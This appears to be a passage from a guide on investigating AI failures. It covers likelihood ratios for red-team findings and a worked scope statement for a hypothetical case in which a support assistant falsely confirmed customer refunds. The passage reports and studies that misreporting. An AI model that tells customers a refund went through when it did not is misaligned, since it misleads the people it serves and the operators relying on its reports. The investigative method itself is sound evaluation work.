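Kaur's calculations show that the same observation can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. If a red-team procedure wrongly reports a harmful output 1% of the time, one reproduced harmful output favours, by a factor of 100, the hypothesis that the model can produce it. But one harmful output in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.1% over a rate of 0.05% by a factor of only 1.54.

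### A scope statement for the refund failures

Suppose the investigator checks 30,000 random conversations from July against the payment records and finds 60 false confirmations. The investigator sets these aside until the repairs for A and B are final, then predicts that the two together will fix more than half of them. Chats that rarely fail again will count as unexplained. (Leaving them out would raise the share fixed from 75% to 83%.) The finished report could describe the result like this:

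In July, version 4.2 of the support assistant falsely confirmed a refund in about 0.2% of web chats. Two mechanisms appear to account for most of these failures: the model misreads an error from the refund tool, or it copies an earlier phrase that promises a refund. The investigators tested this explanation on 60 failures they had not used to develop it, which they found by checking 30,000 randomly chosen conversations against the payment records. The sample excludes customers who opted out of data storage. Repairing both mechanisms fixed 45 of the 60 failures (75%, and at least 64% at 95% confidence), while a random intervention of the same strength fixed 3. The repairs damaged 2 of 60 matched successes and none of 3,000 randomly chosen successes, which puts the overall damage rate at no more than 0.1% at 95% confidence. The explanation does not cover the other 15 failures, of which six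 involve an insistent customer and no tool error, three have no known cause, and six recurred too rarely in reruns to test. The investigators have not tested other versions, products or months.
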